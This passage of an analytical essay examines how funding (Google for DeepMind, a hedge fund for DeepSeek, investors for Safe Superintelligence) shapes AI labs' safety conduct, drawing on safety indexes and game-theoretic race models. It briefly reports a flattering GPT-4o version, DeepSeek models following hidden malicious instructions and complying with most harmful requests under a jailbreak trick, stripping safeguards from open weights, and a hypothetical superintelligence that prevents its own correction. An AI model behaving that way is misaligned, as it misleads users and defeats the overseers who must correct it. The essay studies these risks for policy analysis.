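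Google kept funding DeepMind through large losses. The lab lost about £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. In 2019, Google's parent company, Alphabet, also wrote off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million, for 2020, after its revenue tripled to £826 million. But the revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which used DeepMind's research for things like more natural computer speech. Since Alphabet was on both sides of these deals, the profit is weak evidence of what an independent customer would have paid.

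The money paid for at least one result that few commercial labs would have waited for. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. In Dewatripont and Maskin's terms, DeepMind looks like the long project that returns more than it costs, though Alphabet couldn't have known that in 2018.

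DeepMind's work with British hospitals was a harder test of its accountability. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave the lab the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned doctors of kidney damage. New Scientist revealed the scale of the transfer in 2016, and the next year Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. DeepMind had also appointed a panel of independent reviewers, who published yearly reports on its health work. The panel lasted only as long as the company wanted it, and it came to an end after DeepMind announced in November 2018 that the app's team would move to Google. The regulator had power over the hospitals whether or not the app made money.

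The founders had sought firmer protection. Soon after the sale they began asking Google for more independence, and they eventually proposed a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Instead, a body made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. By then the founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the lab and its research and would keep both even if researchers resigned, and few other backers would have covered losses of nearly £500 million a year.

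DeepMind still seems to lack the kind of independent authority its founders wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, said it was unclear which body inside DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

### The turn to products

Google and DeepMind both had chatbots before ChatGPT came out but kept them from the general public. Google let small groups try one called LaMDA, and DeepMind described its own, Sparrow, in September 2022 without releasing it. After ChatGPT became popular, Google's managers declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. Google released a rival, Bard, in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that a manager in charge of AI ethics reviews had overruled staff who thought Bard wasn't ready. The manager replied that senior executives had made the decision and had chosen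 a limited, experimental launch.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. The lab pooled staff and computing power to build Gemini, the model behind Google's chatbot. In October 2024 it took over the team that made the Gemini app.

DeepMind also became more guarded about its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had blocked research showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it suppressed papers on security flaws.

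Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety tests. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had promised to be open about such things. Google called the release experimental, but within days anyone could use the model for free. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, which did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. It published more about its tests later that month. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which the company denied.

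### Commercial pressure or more dangerous models?

As with OpenAI, products can't explain all of these changes, because the models also became much more powerful. The program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 could not help anyone make a weapon, so nobody expected a model card or a safety framework for it. DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a year after the merger. Counting safety documents would make DeepMind look more careful once it had products, but counting late ones would make it look less careful, because the earlier models had no deadlines to miss.

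AlphaFold allows a fairer comparison, since it did much the same job before and after the merger. DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. When it described AlphaFold 3 in Nature in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered outsiders a website with limited features. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company, was using the program to look for new drugs. Hundreds of scientists protested, and six months later DeepMind released the code for academic use. Safety may partly explain why DeepMind withheld the code, since the newer version could do more and the company had consulted experts about biological misuse, but the prospect of drug sales very likely played a part too.

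The danger of the models also can't explain why managers would block a paper for making Gemini look bad. Competition and danger both contributed to the late model card. Google probably released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the card was ready to keep up with rivals, but it had promised to publish safety information only because models had become more dangerous.

In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, probably partly because armed forces were eager to buy general-purpose models. They had little use for DeepMind's earlier program that played Go. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also reversed bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, so having a rich parent company seems to have made little difference.

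Meta's research lab lost priority to products in a different way. Facebook, as Meta was then called, set up FAIR in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Its researchers published freely and gave away tools such as PyTorch, which much of the industry uses to build AI models. After ChatGPT, Meta created a separate group for AI products, and in 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, it spent billions of dollars on a new team to build superintelligence. That October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but none from the newest team. LeCun soon left to found a start-up. Meta was making about $60 billion a year in profit and could easily have kept paying for FAIR, but its managers wanted something else from AI.

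### The hedge fund behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had no AI products to protect. Liang Wenfeng had built it into one of China's largest quantitative hedge funds, which use mathematical models to trade. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money and chips.

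Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that venture capitalists wanted quick commercial returns, which did not suit a lab that put research first. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek was short of advanced chips, not money, and that it priced its models only slightly above cost. *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, by crossingriver, says he also turned down money from Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies.

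DeepSeek still sold software developers access to its models, and in January 2025 its free app became the most downloaded on Apple's American app store. DeepSeek did not need the sales because High-Flyer funded it, but it had users, which a straight-shot lab would not.

In 2026, DeepSeek's costs outgrew what its parent fund could pay. In April, DIGITIMES Asia relayed a report that DeepSeek was seeking at least $300 million from outsiders for the first time. By June it had raised about $7.4 billion. The fund managed about $10 billion and returned 56.6% in 2025, according to Catenaa. A fund of that size that kept a fifth of a 50% gain would earn $1 billion, less than a seventh of what DeepSeek raised.

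Rivalry also played a part. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising the money. DeepSeek reacted to a competitor's model within weeks, even though it had no pressing need for sales.

Liang gave up very little control. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* reported that he put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself. The other investors' 30 billion yuan bought roughly 8.5% of a company valued at about 351 billion. Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said investors had to leave their money in for five years and received no votes. In Hirschman's terms, they have neither exit nor voice, although DeepSeek may need to please them when it next raises money.

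China's national AI fund appears to be the exception. Catenaa reported that only the fund received a vote and shares in DeepSeek itself. Sacra, which researches private companies, also mentions an exception for the fund. The only outsider with a vote is therefore a state investor meant to strengthen China's AI industry. It might restrain DeepSeek if a model threatened China's security, but it has less reason to worry about misuse abroad.

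Liang still says research comes first. The Decoder reported that he told investors he puts AGI ahead of short-term profit and will keep releasing open models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that managers had told potential investors much the same while seeking more money to expand computing capacity.

DeepSeek's finances mostly support him. The company doesn't yet depend on sales for its funding, though investors have started to judge it by them. The Information put annual revenue at $400 million or more, so at the lower figure the June round equaled about 18 years of sales. The Information also reported that fast-growing revenue was helping DeepSeek raise a second round of the same size, and that the company might list its shares in Shanghai in 2027. Sacra relays a Crunchbase report that DeepSeek raised $15.9 billion in October, about twice as much as The Information had described.

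### How capable and how well guarded are DeepSeek's models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests DeepSeek's models. The latest DeepSeek results that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which compares GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and several American models.

| Test (scores in %) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
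|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the puzzles. Otherwise, the two Chinese models' scores are too close to tell apart, and on science questions they nearly match those of the American models.

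Like DeepSeek, Z.ai is Chinese and publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. But Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had $105 million of revenue in 2025. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, including DeepSeek V4, though far more often than the American ones. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to hijack with instructions hidden in emails or documents. The company with public shareholders therefore had the better safeguards, but its model was about two months newer, and one pair of models cannot show that funding made the difference.

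CAISI's main evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, used nine tests in five fields and compared the model with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6. To combine the results, CAISI treated the models as students sitting an exam. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then put the models' abilities on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models. It also found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

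A harsher evaluation came in September 2025, when CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 tests, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, it complied with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

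CAISI has a stake in the result. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks. The centre's new name follows President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). When the 2025 evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement published by NIST that it was clear that "American AI dominates".

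This position could affect which tests CAISI chooses and which findings it emphasises, but CAISI probably did not invent the gap. It fixed its set of tests before seeing the May results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores, and reported a cost advantage for DeepSeek that was awkward for American companies. Other evaluations also put DeepSeek behind, though the estimates differ on how far. DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that V4 Pro was comparable on 70 narrow hacking tasks to an American model released five months earlier.

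The results on safeguards need more caution because, in July, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any. The results fairly reflect what someone who downloads DeepSeek V4 can do with it, but people who use DeepSeek's own app may meet stronger safeguards, which CAISI did not test.

### Open weights, missing safety policies

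DeepSeek is unusually open about how it builds models. It publishes their weights and detailed technical papers, and in September 2025 Nature published its peer-reviewed paper on R1. Because the weights are public, CAISI could test V4 without DeepSeek's permission, which nobody outside Google can do with Gemini.

DeepSeek is much less open about its training data and safety policies. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave it zero for explaining how it acquires training data, although the company has described its sources in general terms. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek had published neither a safety framework nor a policy to protect whistleblowers, and the company did not answer the institute's questions. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about what a DeepSeek model does, but they can't tell what dangers would lead the company to withhold one.

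DeepSeek also can't recall a faulty model once people have downloaded its open weights, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. OpenAI can withdraw a faulty model, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that open-weight models fared worst in a comparison of how models behave when they act on their own.

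Outsiders have had more success holding DeepSeek accountable for its app. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' conversations open to the internet. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the problem. Within weeks Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app and South Korea's suspended new downloads. DeepSeek changed its privacy practices, and South Korea let downloads resume in April. The regulators had this power because DeepSeek had users in their countries, even though it did not depend on those users for money.

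### What the AI Safety Index can compare

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven experts gave nine companies letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, based on 37 indicators. Their evidence came from public documents and companies' survey answers, up to 3 June. The experts decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute converted their grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

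| Company | Who mainly paid for its AI work | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Customers and investors | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | Meta's advertising business | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Customers and investors | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba and cloud customers | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner, and investors | 0.65 | No |
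| DeepSeek | High-Flyer | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Customers and investors | 0.33 | No |

The four companies without a rich parent score 1.54 on average, and the other five score 1.06. The first group's lead depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, without which its average falls to about 0.6. The scores are therefore weak evidence that dependence on customers makes a company safer. Anthropic's high score may owe more to its founders' concern for safety than to who pays for it.

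Nationality is at least as good an explanation. The three Chinese companies all score below 0.9, whether a hedge fund, a technology group or the stock market funds them. Chinese companies also answer to regulators who may see documents that the public does not. The index's researchers gave the experts a guide to Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but the experts could still grade only the information they had.

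The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is itself an indicator and also gives the institute more evidence. The institute admits that it can't easily distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, and that it may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. It also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

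Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. This is the index's most informative finding for this question because it covers both kinds of company. Anthropic and OpenAI need customers to pay for their research, while DeepMind and Meta's AI teams have owners that could fund a pause for years. Fear of falling behind seems to have affected all four.

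The index can't be used to compare labs that sell products with labs that don't, because all nine companies offer models to the public. The institute chose them mainly because they had released the most capable models, a criterion that excludes Safe Superintelligence and most other neolabs. Some of the index's indicators, such as user privacy and watermarks on AI-generated material, would make little sense for a lab with no users. The nine companies also differ in country, size, founders and openness as well as in funding, and nine cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

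DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. If it lists its shares in Shanghai and comes to rely on sales, researchers could compare its conduct before and after the change, under the same founder and government. As with DeepMind, the comparison would be complicated because DeepSeek's models will probably have become more dangerous in the meantime.

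## Safe Superintelligence: one goal, investors' money and no product

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. Unlike DeepSeek, SSI has no parent company and no users. It is the purest example of an AI lab insulated from product revenue. More than two years after it was founded, outsiders know very little about what it does.

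### "Scale in peace"

Safe Superintelligence calls itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". It treats safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together, and plans to improve capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them. The company argues that this approach lets it "scale in peace".

SSI's promise to go as fast as possible is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab without customers can take its time, unless SSI would slow down whenever safety fell behind. Suppose its researchers could improve capabilities by 5 units a year but safety by only 3. If both started at the same level, the researchers would have to limit capabilities to 3 units a year. SSI has not explained how it measures capabilities or safety, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever had to slow down.

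Sutskever told Bloomberg in 2024 that by "safe" he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not the moderation of offensive content. The comparison is demanding because owners of commercial reactors had to satisfy written standards and inspectors who could demand changes. The managers of the early weapons plants, however, judged for themselves what was safe enough, and SSI's founders are in much the same position.

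### Nvidia's investment

SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Its valuation rose more than sixfold although it had no revenue and had published no research.

In November 2025 Sutskever argued that SSI did not need as much computing power as its rivals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, how SSI could tell its good ideas from its bad ones without more computing power. Sutskever replied that rivals spent much of their money on running models for customers and on the engineers and salespeople a product needs. He added that new ideas could be shown to work on a small scale, and that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design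 behind today's language models, had used more than 64 chips. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had raised in total.

SSI changed course on 27 July 2026, when the chip maker Nvidia announced an investment. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" and that the money would increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Neither company disclosed the amount. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) cited a reported $5 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of "multiple billions" and put SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion. Sutskever had put the total at $3 billion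 eight months earlier, so Nvidia probably supplied most of the difference.

NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Its decision is some evidence that SSI has found something, because Nvidia saw work that almost nobody else outside SSI had seen. But Nvidia also sells chips to SSI, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

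A hypothetical chip maker might invest $5 billion in a lab that then spends $4 billion of the money on the investor's chips, which cost $1.5 billion to make. The chip maker would get $5 billion of shares for a net outlay of $2.5 billion, so it could invest with less confidence that the research would succeed. But if it could have sold the same chips to someone else for $4 billion, the shares would effectively cost it $5 billion. Nvidia may well be in that position while chips are scarce, which would make its investment better evidence of its confidence in the research.

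### The model expected in August

The reports that SSI was about to release its first model came mainly from people connected with its investors. In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides had invested, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release a model that month, according to 机器之心. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model and that its release would be the most important of the year. He did not name the developer. Andrew Curran, an AI news commentator, then relayed what he called an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning after its developers have finished training it.

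People concluded from these hints that the model was SSI's. Globes reported that the company intended to launch by early the following week, and that experts guessed the model could change its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while reading a document.

SSI did not confirm these reports, and no release appears to have followed by early December. The missing release doesn't show that SSI was being cautious. It may have had a model ready and held it back, but it may also have run into technical trouble or never have planned an August release. Investors' hints are weak evidence of what SSI has built, because investors gain when other people expect great things from a company they partly own.

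### What SSI has disclosed about safety

SSI published no research in its first two years, and for a long time its website had only a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to 机器之心. Most of what outsiders know about its approach to safety comes from that statement and Sutskever's interview with Patel.

| Subject | What SSI or Sutskever has said | What those statements leave out |
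|---|---|---|
| Methods | SSI works on safety and capabilities together, and Sutskever favours AI that cares about all sentient life | The techniques, and any results from them |
| Testing | Safety will always stay ahead of capabilities | Which tests SSI uses, and what result would make it stop |
| Governance | Staff, investors and business model are all aligned with the goal | Who could halt the work against Sutskever's wishes |
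| Security | The business model protects security from short-term commercial pressure | How SSI guards its models against theft, and how it contains them during tests |

Sutskever did give Patel a reason to study safety and capabilities together. He thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do, often failing to apply what they have learned to new situations. He suggested that this is partly why AI is hard to align, since a model that has learned human values in training may not apply them reliably elsewhere. If he is right, a better way of learning would make AI both more capable and safer. But a model that generalises well could also pursue a bad goal more competently, and without published results nobody outside SSI can judge which effect is larger. Sutskever called such questions unanswerable for now. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest AI systems, but did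 not know how to impose one.

SSI has reason to keep its methods secret, since rivals could copy them, but that reason doesn't apply to everything in the right-hand column. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies on dangerous abilities without revealing how they train their models. SSI could likewise say which test results would make it stop, or promise to protect employees who report a danger. It may have no legal duty to do so, because some rules for AI developers apply only above a certain revenue.

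### Sutskever's case for and against the straight shot

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight for superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe" and argued both sides. In favour of the plan, he said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs, while a lab that stays out can concentrate on research and emerge only when it is ready. Against it, he said that people need to see powerful AI at work because reading an essay about it doesn't have the same effect.

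He said SSI might change its plan because superintelligence might take a long time and because there is value in having the best AI out in the world. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person does, and then surpasses people, was 5 to 20 years away.

Over the previous year Sutskever had come to think it more important to release AI "incrementally and in advance", and he said this might affect SSI's plans. He argued that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine systems much more powerful than those they use every day. He predicted that once AI starts to feel powerful, companies will become much more paranoid about safety, competitors will cooperate on it, and governments and the public will want to act.

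This differs from OpenAI's usual argument for iterative deployment, which is that users help to find faults. Sutskever wanted people to see the AI so that they would take it seriously. Events in 2026 partly support his prediction, since OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training and their chief executives called for a wider slowdown. But they did so after accidents involving models that were not in public use. The developers were alarmed by what their own staff had seen, so companies may not need a public release to change their minds, though voters still may.

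Patel himself raised the objection about faults, saying he could not think of another field of engineering in which people had made something safer mostly by thinking about how to do so. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them.

The comparison suits ordinary faults, but engineers have sometimes prepared successfully for accidents that had not yet happened. American regulators required containment buildings around commercial reactors long before one melted down, and at Three Mile Island the building kept most of the radioactive material inside. After an aircraft crash, investigators can also study the wreckage and repair the rest of the fleet, whereas people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligent system that could prevent them from correcting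 it. That possibility strengthens the case for finding faults in weaker systems first, but it also gives reason to doubt that users will find all the important ones.

Sutskever replied that SSI would release its AI gradually even under the straight-shot plan. He said the only question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door", but that is most of what the two sides disagree about. If AI capability had ten levels, a company with products would release a model at each level, while a straight-shot lab would release nothing until level 8 and then release models at levels 9 and 10. Both approaches are gradual, but a fault that users would have discovered at level 3 would come to light in the straight-shot lab's models at level 8, when it could do far more harm.

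Sutskever also questioned whether SSI would ever release a finished product. He compared the system he had in mind to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a brilliant student who knows little and learns each job by doing it. Learning on the job would let people watch the system develop, but it would make tests before release less informative, because the system would have changed six months after passing them. SSI would have to keep testing it while people used it, which would require monitoring, support staff and complaint channels. Companies with customers build these up over years, but SSI has so far operated without them.

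Patel also warned that if copies of the system learned every job in the economy and pooled what they had learned, the combined system could become superintelligent even if no researcher improved it. Sutskever accepted that wide use could bring very rapid economic growth, but thought that competition would lead companies to specialise. He acknowledged that the argument for a single dominant learner was valid, and offered only a strong intuition against it.

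### A race in which nobody sells anything

SSI claims that it can scale in peace because it has no customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt this. In its mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI, teams cut corners on safety even though none of them sells anything before the race ends.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

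The teams also have a level of "enmity", e, which measures how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's success as with its own. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. Suppose both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one of them lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It would have won half the time anyway, however, and those wins are now slightly riskier, which costs it 0.005. The gain exceeds the cost, so the team lowers its safety, and the other does the same. They stop only when the gain and the cost are equal, at

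s = μ / 2e = 0.5.

The race now ends in disaster half the time. Both teams would have been better off staying at 0.8, but neither could trust the other to do so.

If μ is 2 instead of 1, differences in capability matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners. The formula then gives a safety level of 1, and neither team takes any risk. This result is fragile because it depends on the teams' ignorance.

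Suppose both teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. With an enmity of 1, the second team prefers a 20% chance of success to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.3, where its rival could not win even with no precautions at all. The size of the lead therefore limits how careful the winner can be, which makes close races the most dangerous.

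The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest case. Knowing about rivals usually increases the danger further, but the last row is an exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little, a weak team that knows only its own capability takes large risks to compensate, whereas a team that can see it has a comfortable lead does not. Extra competitors also usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the first figure in the table rises from 0% to 60%, which is a reason to worry about the growing number of neolabs.

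Giving up sales changes none of these quantities directly. In this model, it would make SSI safer only if it led the company to care less about losing. People who start a lab because they think other labs are unsafe have a strong reason to care. But Sutskever told Patel he expected that several very powerful AIs would appear at about the same time and that rival companies would eventually agree on how to align them. Someone who believes that has less to fear from coming second.

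SSI's secrecy might help, since rivals cannot react to progress they can't see, but the model does not cover a case where SSI can study its rivals' public AI systems while they see nothing of its own. Some information also gets out. Sutskever said that when one company succeeds with a new approach, others learn that "something different is possible" even if they can't tell how it works. Rivals may already have learned something similar from Nvidia's announcement that it had seen SSI's research and wanted to invest.

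Secrecy also has drawbacks that the formulas leave out. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can prevent teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to make developers more secretive, which hinders public debate about the risks. The teams in the model also know exactly how safe their AI is. A real lab can be wrong about that, and Bell Labs needed outside physicists to discover that Schön's results were false.

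There is some experimental evidence that people react to rivals this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified AI race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%.

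Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the limit was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They did find that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their first predictions had failed, another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them much. The patterns do fit DeepSeek's decision to raise money soon after Anthropic announced Mythos.

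### When the prize comes only at the end

A company with products earns income even if it doesn't finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves this out, but *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race where teams split the income from an AI market each round in proportion to their speed. If a team is caught ignoring safety, customers reject its product and it earns nothing that round.

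Suppose the market is worth 100 a round and two careful teams earn 50 each. If one team drops its precautions and works 1.5 times as fast, its share rises to 60. With a 10% chance of being found out and earning nothing, it can expect to earn 54, which is more than it earned by being careful. With a 30% chance, it can expect only 42, which is less. This example ignores the cost of the precautions themselves. Customers therefore make a lab safer only when they are likely to notice its carelessness.

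A lab without income escapes both the temptation and the punishment, but its only financial motive is then to win the race to superintelligence. This could make it more reckless near the end. If OpenAI came second, it might still have hundreds of millions of users, while SSI would have some talented staff and chips but no product to sell. To SSI's shareholders, a rival's victory could be almost as bad financially as a disaster, which Armstrong and colleagues would call an enmity close to 1. In their two-team example with μ = 1 and no information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 50%.

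That conclusion depends on SSI having no other way to earn a return. Meta offered to buy the company in 2025, as Sutskever confirmed to Patel, so even a losing lab might find a buyer. SSI could also start selling products, and that fallback might make a straight-shot lab safer in the final stretch, even though the point of the plan is to avoid sales. Sutskever may also care much more about the outcome for humanity than about his shareholders' returns, but then SSI's safety would come mostly from his character rather than its funding.

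### Other neolabs

Most neolabs are more willing than SSI to sell products. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised $2 billion before it had a product. That October the lab introduced Tinker, a service for adapting existing AI models to particular tasks, and it later began releasing its own models.

By September 2026, Thinking Machines Lab was seeking much more money. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* initially put the amount at $1 billion or more, with the company valued at no less than $40 billion before the new investment. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reported that The Information had since put the amount at between $5 billion and $6 billion. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors, so they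 are one backer's account of an unfinished deal.

Nvidia would provide about half of that money. Nvidia says it had already invested in Thinking Machines as part of an agreement to supply at least one gigawatt of computing equipment. An investor that owns part of both SSI and Thinking Machines has less reason to care which of them wins, so in the race model it should be a calming influence. But Nvidia also sells more chips when labs race each other, and that income probably matters more to it than a small stake in either company.

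Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded after leading reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, raised its money in two tranches at very different prices. With this arrangement, a neolab's headline valuation can exaggerate how much confidence its backers have in it. Suppose investors pay $200 million for 20% of a company, which values it at $1 billion, and then $200 million for another 4%, which values it at $5 billion. The company can announce a valuation of $5 billion, although its investors have paid $400 million for 24% of it, an average valuation of about $1.7 billion. Investors who bought most of their shares at the lower price can also be more patient, because they would still have a profit if the company lost half its stated value.

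Investors were still willing to fund well-known researchers at the end of 2026. In December, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a start-up that had hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That is about $28 million per employee. SSI, which had a little over 50 employees in August by Globes' count, had raised up to $140 million per employee.

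### What would make investors stop?

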